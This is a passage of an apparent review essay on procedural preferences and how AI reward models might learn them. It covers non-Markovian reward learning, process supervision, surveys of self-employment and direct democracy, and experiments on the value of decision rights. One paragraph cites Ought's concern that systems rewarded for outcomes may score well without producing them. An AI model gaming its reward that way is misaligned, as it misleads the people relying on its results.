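The studies suggest that people's comparisons depend on the question they are asked as well as on their preferences. If a developer asks Ana "Which translation is better?", her answers won't show whether she wants to do the translating herself, and the developer may conclude that she doesn't. Asking "Which way of getting this translated would you prefer?" gives her a chance to say so, but it might also prompt her to claim a preference she wouldn't otherwise have thought of.

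As a remedy, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of judgements for different rules. In their lottery example, one set would show that winning is better than losing, and the other that buying a ticket is a mistake. A developer could similarly ask Ana separately about the text and about who should write it.

It is hard to know how stable Ana's answers would be. The subjects in these studies were applying payoffs they had just been taught, and had no personal stake in where the van went. Ana has been translating for years, so a change of wording may sway her less.

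### Learning what to remember

The reward functions in the delivery game depended only on the current step. A designer who adds history to the state by hand has to know in advance which parts of it matter. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, developed a method that learns what to remember along with the reward. It scores a trajectory by

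$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state, a set of numbers that the program carries from one step to the next, and $\delta$ is the rule for updating it. The program receives only a total score for each trajectory and must find a reward, an updating rule and an initial hidden state that together reproduce those scores.

Early and colleagues tested this on several tasks in which an agent moves around a square. In the "key" task, a treasure zone gives 1 point per step, but only after the agent has collected a key from another zone. In the "charger" task, the treasure zone gives more points the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone, up to a maximum after 50 steps. The ordinary state records only the agent's position, so the same position in the treasure zone can give different rewards.

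On the key task, a model without memory predicted the total scores with a mean squared error of 7.76. The model that did best across all the tasks had an error of 0.39. Its hidden states had separated by whether the agent had the key, although nobody had told the model that there was a key. Agents trained with this model came closest to the performance of agents that had the true rewards and the true hidden information.

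In these experiments, the scores came from a program that knew the true rewards, not from people. An exact total is much more informative than a person's opinion about which of two clips is better. To imitate human error, the researchers swapped some of the scores between trajectories. On all but one measure, they had to swap at least 30% before their best version did as badly as the memoryless model with perfect scores. So the method can find this kind of dependence on history when the data contain it, even with a fair amount of noise. The experiments don't show whether human ratings contain enough information for it to work.

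Given enough ratings of Ana's weeks, a program like this might learn to remember who did Monday's letter. But Early and colleagues mention other things a hidden state could hold, such as a preference about the order of events, the effect of earlier events on someone's mood, and biases in how people combine their experiences into an overall rating. They add that the mathematics is the same whether the hidden information is in the world or in the rater's mind.

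One such bias is the peak–end rule, the tendency to rate an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose a traveller rates her enjoyment of each day of two five-day holidays. Every day of the first is a 6, while the days of the second are 2, 2, 9, 2 and 9. The first holiday has the higher total, 30 against 24, but if she rates each holiday as a whole by averaging its best day and its last, she gives the first a 6 and the second a 9.

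A travel-planning agent that learned from her ratings would then book more holidays of the second kind. Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should maximise rewards that include such a bias or try to remove the bias first. They leave that question to people with more relevant expertise, but insist that the reward model has to represent the bias in either case. More ratings can't settle the question, because the traveller would give the second holiday more stars whether she values a strong finish or has forgotten the dull days.

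Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, applied a similar idea to human judgements. Their model uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and scores a clip by

$$\sum_t w_t\, r_t.$$

The reward $r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole clip. This allows for cases where a few striking moments dominate someone's judgement.

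On four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot navigated a maze, agents trained with this model scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for a memoryless reward model and 24 for a model based on the design of Early and colleagues. Agents trained with the benchmark's own reward function scored 59. On robot-arm tasks, the advantage over the memoryless model was much smaller, at 75 against 73. In a separate demonstration, 300 human judgements were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot a double backflip. A memoryless reward failed because it couldn't track how many times the robot had turned.

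The researchers supplied the judgements themselves. They knew the tasks well and were trying to judge progress towards a known goal. The model also did well with artificial judgements from a program that used memoryless rewards, so part of its advantage may come from producing rewards that are easier to learn from, rather than from any role that history plays in human preferences. Nobody had to choose between two ways of achieving the same thing, and when the judgements did depend on history, the history helped to show whether the robot was succeeding.

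Kim and colleagues trained their agents on the rewards $r_t$ and left out the weights $w_t$, which bears on the question about biases. This removes some of the distortion if the weights reflect how striking moments skew people's judgements, but it discards part of what people want if those moments really do matter more to them. The researchers didn't present this choice as a way of correcting biases, and they suggested that future work could use the weights in training.

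### What reaches a language model's reward model

A language model's reward model usually scores only a prompt and an answer, not who did the work or how. A preference about process can still affect the score if it changes the text. "Here is the finished translation" and "Here are three hints for the line you're stuck on" are different answers, and raters who think people should do their own work can prefer the second. The reward model may then learn to give hints higher scores. But those scores will reflect what the raters thought was best for someone who sent that prompt, and Ana may not have been one of those raters.

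Treating an answer as a single step also makes the choice between partial return and regret much less important. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that either assumption yields the main method for training language models on human feedback. The difference would matter more if people judged longer interactions. An agent that handles Ana's correspondence for an afternoon could leave a log of everyone it contacted and every job it took over, and a rater who read the log could object to some of this even if every letter was perfect. In April 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, developers did not yet widely use judgements of multi-turn interactions for training. Their experiments suggest that the wording of the question would affect whether people judging such interactions considered the process at all.

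Some developers already reward individual steps in a language model's reasoning, but usually for a different purpose. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues for judging systems by their steps and not just by their final results. Ought, the research organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit, gives the example of finding out whether iron supplements would help someone. A sound method would be to search for relevant studies, discard the unreliable ones and combine the rest. Because each step makes sense, one can trust the conclusion without waiting to see what happens to the person who takes the supplements.

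Ought has two main reasons for this approach. First, for some tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, data about outcomes are expensive or impossible to collect. Second, a system rewarded for good outcomes may find ways to score well without producing them, which could be catastrophic if the system is very capable. In both cases, Ought values good reasoning as a means to more reliable results and safer systems.

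Rewarding each correct step could make the assistant a better translator, but it would not teach the assistant when to leave the work to Ana. To teach that, raters would also have to judge whether the assistant should have taken each step at all.

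## Field studies and surveys of procedural utility

Economists and psychologists have studied people with a personal stake in how outcomes come about, including workers, voters and litigants, unlike the people who rated van routes and robot clips. Most of these researchers compare how satisfied people are under different processes and try to control statistically for differences in outcomes.

### Well-being from the process itself

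Frey, Benz and Stutzer's concept of procedural utility has two parts besides the idea that a process can matter apart from its results. The first is that utility means well-being. Frey and colleagues return to an older sense of utility that covers pleasure, pain and satisfaction with life, which researchers can measure by asking people. In much of modern economics, a person's utility is just a number that summarises her choices.

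The second part explains why a process would affect well-being. Frey and colleagues borrow from psychology the idea that people need autonomy (organising their own actions), competence (feeling capable and effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to other people and respected as a member of the group). For example, university staff who get a proper hearing before a decision learn that their colleagues take them seriously.

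One objection to procedural utility is that a good process is just another outcome. Frey and colleagues accept that "outcome" can be defined to include everything people value. But the outcomes in economists' models are usually instrumental ones such as income, so a separate name draws attention to something the models leave out. Frey and colleagues compare the term to "transaction costs", the costs of arranging a deal. Economists could have kept calling these "costs", but the new term helped them explain things they had overlooked.

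That defence of the name does not answer the emptiness objection. Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Do Workers Enjoy Procedural Utility?*, accept that procedural utility is vulnerable to this objection, and conclude that researchers must specify when procedural utility should be higher or lower and have a way to measure it. Frey and colleagues predict that process matters more to people who cannot easily leave, such as the parties to a lawsuit, than to shoppers who can go to another shop. Predictions like this can turn out to be wrong, because satisfaction scores come from a separate question and not from the behaviour itself.

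### Being one's own boss

A self-employed person and an employee may do similar work for similar money, but only the employee has a boss. In *Being Independent Is a Great Thing*, Frey and Benz (2003) compared the job satisfaction of self-employed people and employees, using surveys of 11,700 people in West Germany, 13,380 in Britain and 3,431 in Switzerland. The German and British surveys covered the same people year after year.

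| Country | Scale | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1984–2000 | 0–10 | 7.45 | 7.24 |
| Britain, 1991–1999 | 1–7 | 5.61 | 5.40 |
| Switzerland, 1999 | 0–10 | 8.47 | 8.06 |

The differences stayed about as large after Frey and Benz controlled for income, working hours, education, occupation and industry. They are modest, between a tenth and a quarter of a standard deviation, so many employees are happier in their jobs than many self-employed people.

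Frey and Benz looked at how the same person's satisfaction changed, because cheerful people might simply be more likely to start businesses. People who became self-employed and stayed so gained about 0.35 points in both West Germany and Britain. Some of that could be the pleasure of any successful move, but employees who made a single move between firms gained only 0.14 points in West Germany and 0.07 in Britain. But people who gave up self-employment became no less satisfied. Their businesses may have failed, or they may have found that they didn't much like working for themselves.

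East Germany provided a kind of natural experiment. The socialist government had severely restricted self-employment, and in its last year in power about 2% of workers were self-employed. By 1993, about 7% were. In 1990, newly self-employed people scored about 1.5 points higher than employees on the ten-point scale, after allowing for how satisfied they remembered being with life five years earlier. But this estimate probably rests on about two dozen people, since only 3.4% of the 2,675 workers surveyed that year were self-employed, and about a quarter of those were newly self-employed. In later years, the effect for all self-employed East Germans was at most about half as large.

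Frey and Benz also examined why the self-employed were more satisfied with their jobs, using British survey questions about satisfaction with particular aspects of work. Controlling for satisfaction with job security and hours did not reduce the advantage of self-employment, but it disappeared once they controlled for satisfaction with "the actual work itself" and with being able to use one's initiative. They concluded that people value independence for its own sake. That goes a little too far, because satisfaction with the work itself is very close to general job satisfaction, and it can rise because the work has changed, as when a translator leaves an agency and can stop translating instruction manuals and translate only novels.

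Frey and colleagues concede in a footnote that nobody can hold outcomes perfectly constant here, because surveys miss many features of a job. They add that the freedom of being one's own boss could also count as an outcome, but they prefer to call it procedural because it comes from a different way of making decisions.

Later research suggests the benefit is smaller or shorter-lived than it first appeared. Hanglberger and Merz, also using German panel data, allowed for people looking forward to a new job and then getting used to it. This cut the estimated effect of self-employment on job satisfaction by two-thirds, and the rest was gone after three years. Binder and Coad (2014) discuss why self-employed people can be much happier with their work but no happier with their lives. One possible explanation is that they work so much that they have less time for everything else. Another is that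 the self-employed include both people pursuing an opportunity and people escaping unemployment. The link with job satisfaction has held up well enough that *Self-employment and Subjective Well-Being* (Binder and Blankenberg, 2021) still discusses explanations for it.

### Being asked about pay

Within a firm, it is easier to separate the process from at least one of its results. Benz and Stutzer used a 1998 survey of 22,622 British employees that recorded their pay, their satisfaction with it, and whether managers frequently asked for their views on pay. Only about 6% said managers did.

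Frequent consultation raised the probability of being one point more satisfied with pay, on a five-point scale, by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 percentage points for an increase in hourly pay from about £5.20 to £8.60. However, about a third of the consultation effect disappeared when Benz and Stutzer allowed for how well managers and employees got on in general, and about another third when they allowed for consultation on other matters such as staffing and safety. The remaining third was still statistically significant, and allowing for satisfaction with other aspects of the job hardly changed it.

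So most of the original effect probably reflected a good workplace rather than the consultation over pay. Even the remainder may not be purely procedural, because the survey recorded pay at the time, and someone whose manager asks about pay may reasonably expect a rise.

Benz and Stutzer also predicted that consultation would matter most to people whose pay was low for their kind of work, because earlier research suggested that people care more about the process when the outcome is bad for them. The data did not support this and, if anything, suggested the opposite. One possible reason is that an employee who gets a poor rise can blame her manager if the decision was careless, but may have to blame herself if she was given a fair hearing.

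### Swiss voters and their foreign neighbours

Switzerland's 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on a law or on public spending. Frey and Stutzer scored these rights in each canton from 1 (weakest) to 6 (strongest) and compared the scores with the life satisfaction of more than 6,000 residents interviewed between 1992 and 1994.

People might be happier in a canton with strong rights because votes lead to better policies. To separate this from the value of having a vote, Frey and Stutzer used the fact that foreign residents live under the same policies but cannot vote on them. They assumed that citizens benefit from both the policies and the process, and foreigners only from the policies. In cantons with weak rights, citizens were 0.55 points more satisfied with life than foreigners on a ten-point scale. In cantons with strong rights, they were 0.80 points more satisfied.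 The estimate of procedural utility is the difference between these gaps:

$$0.80 - 0.55 = 0.25.$$

Any advantage that citizens have over foreigners everywhere, such as speaking the language better, cancels out in this subtraction.

With other characteristics taken into account, each extra point of rights raised the share of people who were completely satisfied with their lives by 3.3 percentage points among citizens, but by only about 1 percentage point among foreigners. Frey and Stutzer attributed the difference, about two-thirds of the citizens' increase, to the process. They found no such benefit from voting, or from living in a canton that held more ballots. They suggested that having the right matters more than using it, because people hold the right all year but spend only a short time voting.

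The calculation depends on foreigners getting the same benefit from policy as citizens do. Frey and Stutzer acknowledge having to assume that cantons do not systematically discriminate against foreigners, and argue that this is reasonable because national law settles most of foreigners' economic rights. But foreigners could benefit less even without discrimination. If direct votes bring policy closer to what voters want, they favor the preferences of citizens, which foreigners may not share. A canton might vote for better hiking paths when its foreign residents would have preferred cheaper nurseries. Citizens' extra satisfaction would then come partly from the paths, not only from having the right to vote.

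Language is a more serious problem. Cantons with strong rights are mostly German-speaking, and German-speaking Swiss tend to be more satisfied with their lives. Frey and Stutzer controlled for the language of the canton and still found an effect. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) used newer data and controlled more carefully for language and religion. It found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction after controlling for language.

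Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, reached a similar result with 5,565 people surveyed in 2006. They ran twelve statistical models, varying the measure of direct democracy and the controls, and none showed a substantial positive effect on life satisfaction. They also found a correlation of 0.82 between a canton's direct-democratic rights and its share of German speakers, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Interviewing more people would not help much, because there are only 26 cantons.

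Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter found some evidence that people in cantons with more ballots are more satisfied with how democracy works. An increase from one ballot a year to twelve was associated with a rise of 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The use of the rights mattered more than their existence, which is the reverse of Frey and Stutzer's pattern. Foreigners, who mostly cannot vote, were also more satisfied with Swiss democracy than citizens were, which is some evidence against the idea that exclusion from the process makes people feel worse about it.

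Neither result proves that Swiss citizens are indifferent to having a say. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter compared having rights with using them, and did not repeat the comparison between citizens and foreigners. But if stronger rights have no reliable effect on life satisfaction in a population made up mostly of citizens, there is little point in working out what fraction of the effect is procedural.

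### Accepting an arbitrator's award

Litigants have to act on their judgement of a process, sometimes at considerable expense. In some American federal cases, the court first sends the parties to an arbitrator, and each side can accept the award or reject it and go to trial. *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (Lind, Kulik and colleagues, 1993) reports two studies of people and companies in this position, in disputes involving up to $800,000.

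The litigants' decisions depended more on how fair they thought the procedure had been than on the award, whether the researchers measured the award objectively or by the litigants' own opinion of it. Frey and colleagues treat this as a leading example of procedural utility. They argue that a fair hearing meets people's needs for autonomy, competence and respect, which makes people readier to accept a disappointing award.

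Lind and colleagues proposed a different explanation, the "fairness heuristic". Litigants can't easily tell whether an award is reasonable or what a trial would bring, so they use the fairness of the procedure as a shortcut for deciding whether to accept. A litigant who reasons this way may care only about money, taking a careful hearing as a sign that the arbitrator probably got the amount about right and a careless one as a sign that she could do better in court. The studies found that people deciding for companies also relied on fairness, which fits this explanation well because their own dignity was less obviously at stake.

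Litigants who liked their awards tended to judge the procedure fairer, so a fairness score partly reflects the result. The researchers did not assign fair and unfair hearings at random, and some litigants may have called a hearing unfair because they had already decided to keep litigating.

Psychologists have disagreed about why people care how decisions are made since the early work on procedural justice, the study of how people judge whether procedures are fair. In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people want a say because it helps them get a better result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that people also care what a procedure implies about their standing in a group. Both views predict that people will accept more from an authority they consider fair, so the many findings of that kind are little help in choosing between them. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) list several,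 including that people who judge procedures to be fair are more likely to obey laws and keep to mediated agreements.

Litigants do not always prefer the most efficient procedure. In *The Perception of Justice*, Lind reports that they rated trials and arbitration hearings more favourably than settlement conferences, and that changing the tone of proceedings was more likely to improve satisfaction than measures to save money or time.

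### Queues, prices and lotteries

Other researchers have asked people directly which procedures they find acceptable. In a 1986 survey, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler described a shop that raises the price of snow shovels the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% of respondents called this unfair. In a similar question where buyers had more alternatives, the figure was 63%. Frey and colleagues would expect this drop if people mind a process less when they can walk away from it.

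Bruno Frey and Werner Pommerehne later asked people to judge several ways of dealing with a shortage. Raising the price was considered unfair by 73%, leaving the decision to the local authorities by 57%, and first come, first served by only 24%. A lottery was rated worst, with only 14% considering it fair.

The mother with the treat preferred a coin flip, but neither of her children had done anything to earn it. In a shortage, people may think that someone who got up early, or who needs a shovel to reach a patient, has a better claim than others, and a lottery ignores such claims. A system that learned from the mother that people like lotteries would be wrong about how people want scarce shovels to be allocated.

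Prices did worst when the question was where to put an unwanted facility. Felix Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues interviewed 900 people about this, and Frey and colleagues give the shares who found each procedure acceptable:

| Procedure | Acceptable to |
|---|---|
| Negotiation | 79% |
| Referendum | 39% |
| Lottery | 32% |
| Paying people to accept the facility | 20% |
| Having people pay to avoid it | 4% |

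Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found that offering money to the residents of a village made them less willing to accept a site nearby. Frey and colleagues explain that residents saw the money as a bribe. They add that help with a specific harm, such as soundproofing for homes near an airport, is more likely to win people over. Standard theory, by contrast, holds that cash is at least as good because people can spend it on soundproofing.

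These surveys do not hold the outcome fixed, because a higher price sends the shovels to people with more money and a queue sends them to people with more time. Someone who objects to the price rise may be thinking of a poor neighbour who would go without. To explain their result, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler proposed that customers feel entitled to the usual price and shops to their usual profit, not that people dislike the process. Their proposal would also explain why people accept a price rise when the shop's own costs have gone up. As Frey and colleagues acknowledge, people who condemn a price rise in a survey might also behave differently in a real shortage.

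### What people would give up

A preference learner needs to know what people would choose, but satisfaction scores measure how they feel, and feelings don't always predict choices. For example, a self-employed person whose job satisfaction has fallen back to its old level after three years might still turn down every salaried job she is offered.

Pricing a process by comparing its effect on satisfaction with that of money can give strange results. In Benz and Stutzer's first estimate, being consulted about pay did about one and a half times as much for satisfaction as a 65% pay rise, which would make consultation worth more than a doubling of one's wage. Frey and Stutzer calculated that the procedural benefit of moving from the Swiss canton with the weakest rights to the one with the strongest was larger than the effect of moving from an income below 2,000 francs a month to one above 5,000,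 yet few people in Geneva would give up 3,000 francs a month for easier referendums.

One reason for these results is that money has a surprisingly small effect on reported satisfaction, perhaps because people judge their incomes against other people's. Dividing by this small effect produces large money values for everything else. The estimates for process also include the effects of anything the researchers failed to control for, such as having a friendly manager or speaking German.

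Wages are also an imperfect guide to how much people value a process, even though those who value it should accept less money to have it. Frey and Benz cite evidence that self-employed people tend to earn less and work longer than similar employees, but the self-employed may have expected to earn more when they started. Benz and Stutzer point out that a process can also change how productive people are. Suppose a worker would give up £1 an hour to have a say, and having a say makes her productive enough that the firm can pay her £1 more. Her wage would be the same as at a firm that doesn't consult its workers, and an economist who compared the two would conclude that she puts no value on being consulted.

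Even a correct average would be a poor guide to one person. Some people gained from self-employment and kept it, while others gave it up and were no worse off. The field evidence still gives a designer good reason to include "who decided" and "whether anyone asked her" among the features a program should weigh. But the size of each weight has to come from the person's own choices, preferably ones in which she gives something up for the process she prefers, as people do in laboratory experiments with real money. A gap of 0.21 points between German workers doesn't show whether Ana would give up two hours to translate a text herself, or only ten minutes.

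## Laboratory experiments that put a price on process

An experimenter can put a price on a process by offering people the same money by two routes and seeing how much they will give up to take the one they prefer. Keeping the money the same is hard. Someone who doesn't care about the process may still refuse to hand over a decision because she expects to earn more by her own judgement than by anyone else's.

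### The right to decide

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, addressed this problem in a two-part experiment. In the first part, a principal and an agent each choose one of two risky projects and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. More effort costs more points. Only the choices of the player who holds the decision right take effect, and only that player pays for the effort. The principal starts with the right. She also sets a minimum effort without knowing what the agent has chosen, and the right passes to the agent only if the agent's effort is at least that high.

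In one of the ten games, the principal earns 220 points if her preferred project succeeds, 190 if the agent's succeeds, and 100 if the project fails. An effort of $E$ costs $0.01E^2$ points. Suppose she cares only about her average earnings.

1. Her best effort is 60, which costs 36 points. If she keeps the decision, she has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, an average of 136.
2. If the agent decides, the agent pays for the effort. With the agent's preferred project and an effort of $e$, she gets $100 + 0.9e$ on average.
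3. This also comes to 136 when $e = 40$, so she should hand the decision to any agent who will put in at least 40.
4. Suppose she asks for 65 instead. That effort would bring her 158.5 on average, so she wants an extra 22.5 points before she will give up the decision.

Those 22.5 points are 16.5% of what she earns on average by deciding for herself.

People also care about risk, and perhaps about what the other player earns, so the second part of the experiment accounts for both. Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's choices into two lotteries. The control lottery has the payoffs and odds she would have faced by deciding herself, in this example a 60% chance of 184 and otherwise 64. The delegation lottery has the payoffs and odds she would have faced if the agent had chosen the agent's own project and only just met her minimum, in this example a 65% chance of 190 and otherwise 100.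 Both lotteries also pay another participant what the agent would have earned.

The principal does not know that the lotteries come from her own choices. For each one, she states the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of playing. The computer then draws a random amount. She gets that amount if it is at least what she asked for and otherwise plays the lottery, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

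In the first part, her minimum effort marked the point at which she was indifferent between the two packages, one of which included the right to decide. In the second part, neither does. If the delegation lottery is now worth more to her, the right to decide must have made up the difference:

$$\text{value of deciding} = C(\text{delegation lottery}) - C(\text{control lottery}),$$

where $C$ is the smallest certain payment she would accept. On average, the Swiss subjects valued the delegation lotteries about 17% more highly than the control lotteries.

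### Overconfidence, illusion of control and distrust

People's reluctance to delegate has three obvious rival explanations. They may overrate their own ability. They may have an *illusion of control*, the belief that their luck improves when they act themselves, as when a gambler insists on rolling the dice. Or they may not trust the other party to work hard or consider their interests.

Bartling and colleagues' design rules out overconfidence about skill, because an effort of 60 gives a 60% chance of success whoever chooses it. It also limits the effect of distrust. A principal who expects a lazy agent has no reason to raise her minimum, since the agent will not reach it, and the delegation lottery already assumes that the agent picks the project that suits him. If she hopes he will pick the one that suits her, the method will underestimate how much she values deciding.

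The design is less effective at ruling out an illusion of control. A principal might feel that a project she picked herself, with a 60% chance of success, is a better bet than a 60% lottery on a screen. She would then ask for more effort from the agent in the first part, and the calculation would count her false belief as part of the value she places on deciding.

The other way to deal with false beliefs is to measure them. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked people to bet on either themselves or a partner answering a quiz question correctly, and separately asked how likely they thought each was to get it right. Given those beliefs, people who wanted only money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but participants did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

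Since the design treats a participant's questions and her partner's alike, people with accurate beliefs would have bet on themselves half the time. Overconfidence therefore accounts for 6.4 percentage points of the excess, and the wish for control accounts for the other 8.5. An observer who saw only the bets and assumed that everyone wanted only to make money would have attributed all 14.9 points to overconfidence.

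In the procedure described in an earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), students previewed each logic question for fifteen seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would get it right. They learned only afterwards that they would choose between paired questions, each worth $20 for a correct answer. As they chose, the screen showed their two estimates but not the questions. A student who had given herself a 50% chance and her partner 60%, and still bet on herself, gave up $2 on average, by her own estimates.

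This method accounts for the illusion of control as well as overconfidence, provided that the illusion affects the students' estimates. Doubts about the partner's ability should affect them too. The method may even understate the wish for control because of how the experimenters rewarded accurate estimates. They sometimes let a student bet on her own answer and sometimes gave her a random lottery instead. A student who preferred betting on herself to a random draw had a reason to overstate her chances, which would make her later bets on herself look less costly than they were.

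The researchers also tested whether the premium might arise because people dislike betting on odds they know little about. They showed some students their partner's own estimate, and showed others that estimate plus the partner's score on an earlier quiz and the question's past success rate. The average premium per person did not fall, and on one measure it rose from about 4 percentage points to nearly 8. In the pooled choices, the premium almost disappeared for the best-informed group, but largely because a few people in that group repeatedly paid to *avoid* control.

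People differed widely throughout. By the stricter of two measures, of the 69 students in the 2012 version whose choices followed a consistent rule, 45 showed no premium for control, 18 would pay for it and 6 would pay to avoid it. Most people also gave up control once it became expensive. When the two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points, they nearly always took the better bet.

How the researchers presented the choice may also have mattered. Another group saw the actual questions and never estimated any probabilities. They bet on themselves about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for the students who had their own estimates in front of them. The difference is only suggestive ($p = 0.07$), but it would make sense if people are less willing to pay for control when they can see how much it costs them.

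### Refusing a better algorithm

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, replaced the human partner with computer algorithms. Their 50 participants saw pairs of coloured shapes. In some trials the right shape won £10, and in others the wrong one lost £10. Participants could choose a shape themselves or leave the choice to an algorithm, whose success rate and fee were shown on screen.

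The right shape was random, so participants who chose for themselves were right half the time and averaged £5 in the trials with gains. Half of the algorithms offered more than that after their fees, and someone who wanted only money would have used those, but participants delegated in just 29% of trials. They chose for themselves in nearly half of the trials where delegating was better, but delegated in only about 5% of the trials where choosing was better. Random carelessness would have produced both errors at similar rates.

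On average, participants were indifferent between choosing and delegating when the algorithm was worth £8.15, a premium of £3.15 over £5. A free algorithm that was right 80% of the time was worth only £8, so a participant with the average threshold would still have leaned towards choosing for herself. Part of the premium came from overconfidence, since participants thought they picked the right shape 57% of the time. Adjusting for each person's own estimate reduces the premium to £2.50. In the trials with losses, the same adjustment reduces it from £4.18 to £3.53.

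The stakes were smaller than they appear from these figures. The experimenters paid £7 plus the average result of ten randomly chosen trials, so all the poor delegation decisions together cost a participant about 70 pence. Most people might pay that to avoid sitting through a message that the adviser was choosing.

The control for overconfidence is also incomplete. Participants estimated their accuracy once, at the end, but they could see the shapes before each decision to delegate. Someone who thought she was right 57% of the time could still have felt sure about a particular pair. She had also been instructed to look for rules, "if any", that made some shapes better, and may have thought she was close to finding one. Distrust is a less likely explanation, because an algorithm has no interests of its own and participants could see its success rate, though some might not have believed the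 figure.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that people knew what control was costing them. Participants' estimates of how well they had delegated were accurate on average. But individual estimates had a correlation of only 0.38 with actual performance for losses and 0.27 for gains, so many participants had a poor idea of how well they had delegated.

### Self-reliance, independence and power

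Replacing a person with an algorithm is useful because it removes some of the reasons for wanting control. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated Bartling and colleagues' experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent. They distinguished a desire for independence from other people's decisions, a desire for power over someone else, and a desire for self-reliance, meaning a desire to see one's own decision carried out. The table shows which of these desires could give a principal a reason to keep control.

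| Who decides if the principal delegates | Independence | Power | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A program, with no other person affected | No | No | Yes |
| A program acting for a passive person | No | Yes | Yes |

If power matters, principals should value control more in the third row than in the second. If independence matters, they should value control more in the first row than in the third. Ferreira and colleagues found that principals in both countries placed a significant value on deciding, but of the three desires, only self-reliance clearly contributed to it.

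Distrust of people is therefore a poor explanation of the whole effect. The principals knew that the program would choose the project that paid its own side more and would set its effort at random, and they still valued making the decision themselves. This also suggests that people who want to decide for themselves will mind delegating to a machine no less than delegating to a person.

The result on independence is less secure. Ferreira and colleagues report that a 2017 experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel did find that people valued independence from others. That experiment measured what principals would pay to have their own choice carried out, and the two designs differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference matters. Neither experiment found that people cared much about power for its own sake.

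*Don't patronize me!* proposes a related motive in an experiment on preferences for authorship. It cites research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could influence the prediction slightly. A wish to be an author of the result would explain why a slight influence is enough, but so would a practical wish to catch the algorithm's worst mistakes. To distinguish these motives, an experiment would have to offer people an adjustment that they knew could not improve the prediction.

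### Replications in other groups

The original result has held up well. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) used the same instructions with 210 participants, some acting alone as principals and others in pairs. Their individual principals did not differ significantly from those of Bartling and colleagues. In the published version (2023), they describe the match as remarkably accurate.

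The pairs valued decisions about as highly as individuals did, but this average combined two different groups. Pairs that communicated well and agreed easily placed little or no value on deciding for its own sake. Pairs that communicated less and were unhappy with how they reached decisions placed about five times as much value on it, roughly twice the figure for individuals. Buffat and colleagues sorted the pairs afterwards, using a questionnaire and the chat records, so the difficulty in working together may not have caused the difference. Two people who both badly want to be in charge would also find it harder to agree.

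Students in laboratories don't represent the general population, so research on wider populations is useful. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice of Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz (2025) used a new measure with large general-population samples in nine countries. They found a widespread preference for making one's own choices, even when choosing brings no practical benefit, though its strength varied greatly between countries. Within countries, it was stronger among people who put more weight on self-reliance and personal identity.

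People also seem to value other people's freedom to choose. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 4,902 people in ten countries, who compared sets of options as spectators. A large majority valued freedom itself. This is weaker evidence than a choice with money at stake, because spectators don't pay for the freedom they recommend.

### Giving up choice to avoid a loss

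DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020), in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, asked whether people still care about choosing when they stand to lose money. In their first experiment, 79 students played salespeople under two simulated managers. One manager let them choose how to approach a customer, while the other told them what to do and made them repeat the trial until they obeyed. The program randomly assigned the results and gave both managers the same set of gains and losses.

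Students rated their satisfaction with gains at 7.1 on a nine-point scale when they had chosen for themselves and 6.6 when they had not. For losses, the scores were 2.4 and 2.3, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, a card game with 108 students, choice added 0.7 points to satisfaction with gains and 0.2 to satisfaction with losses on an eleven-point scale. "Losses" in this game meant winning less than the $5 that the researchers described as typical.

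The students in the second experiment then imagined playing again and chose between job offers from the two managers. The manager who allowed choice always paid less. When the gap was $1, 64% chose that manager, but only 36% did at $2 and 7% at $8. Students also chose that manager less often when both offers were below $5 (30%) than when both were above $5 (38%). No real money was at stake in these choices, and students might have been less willing to give up actual pay.

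The instructions also mixed freedom of choice with politeness. One manager said things like "I appreciate your perspective on this", and the other said "Always do as I say." For some students in the first experiment, a computer also made the choice at random, with instructions to watch and learn. With one exception, they were not significantly more or less satisfied under the computer than under either manager. People may have disliked the bossy manager more than they disliked not choosing.

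Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found no drop in the value of control when people faced losses. The two results are compatible if losses make people less pleased to have chosen but no more willing to let someone else choose. Alternatively, the students may simply have cared more about pay when pay was low.

### The same product from a different maker

In the experiments described so far, people could pay to make a decision themselves. Other researchers test how much people care who made a product they receive by changing only its stated maker.

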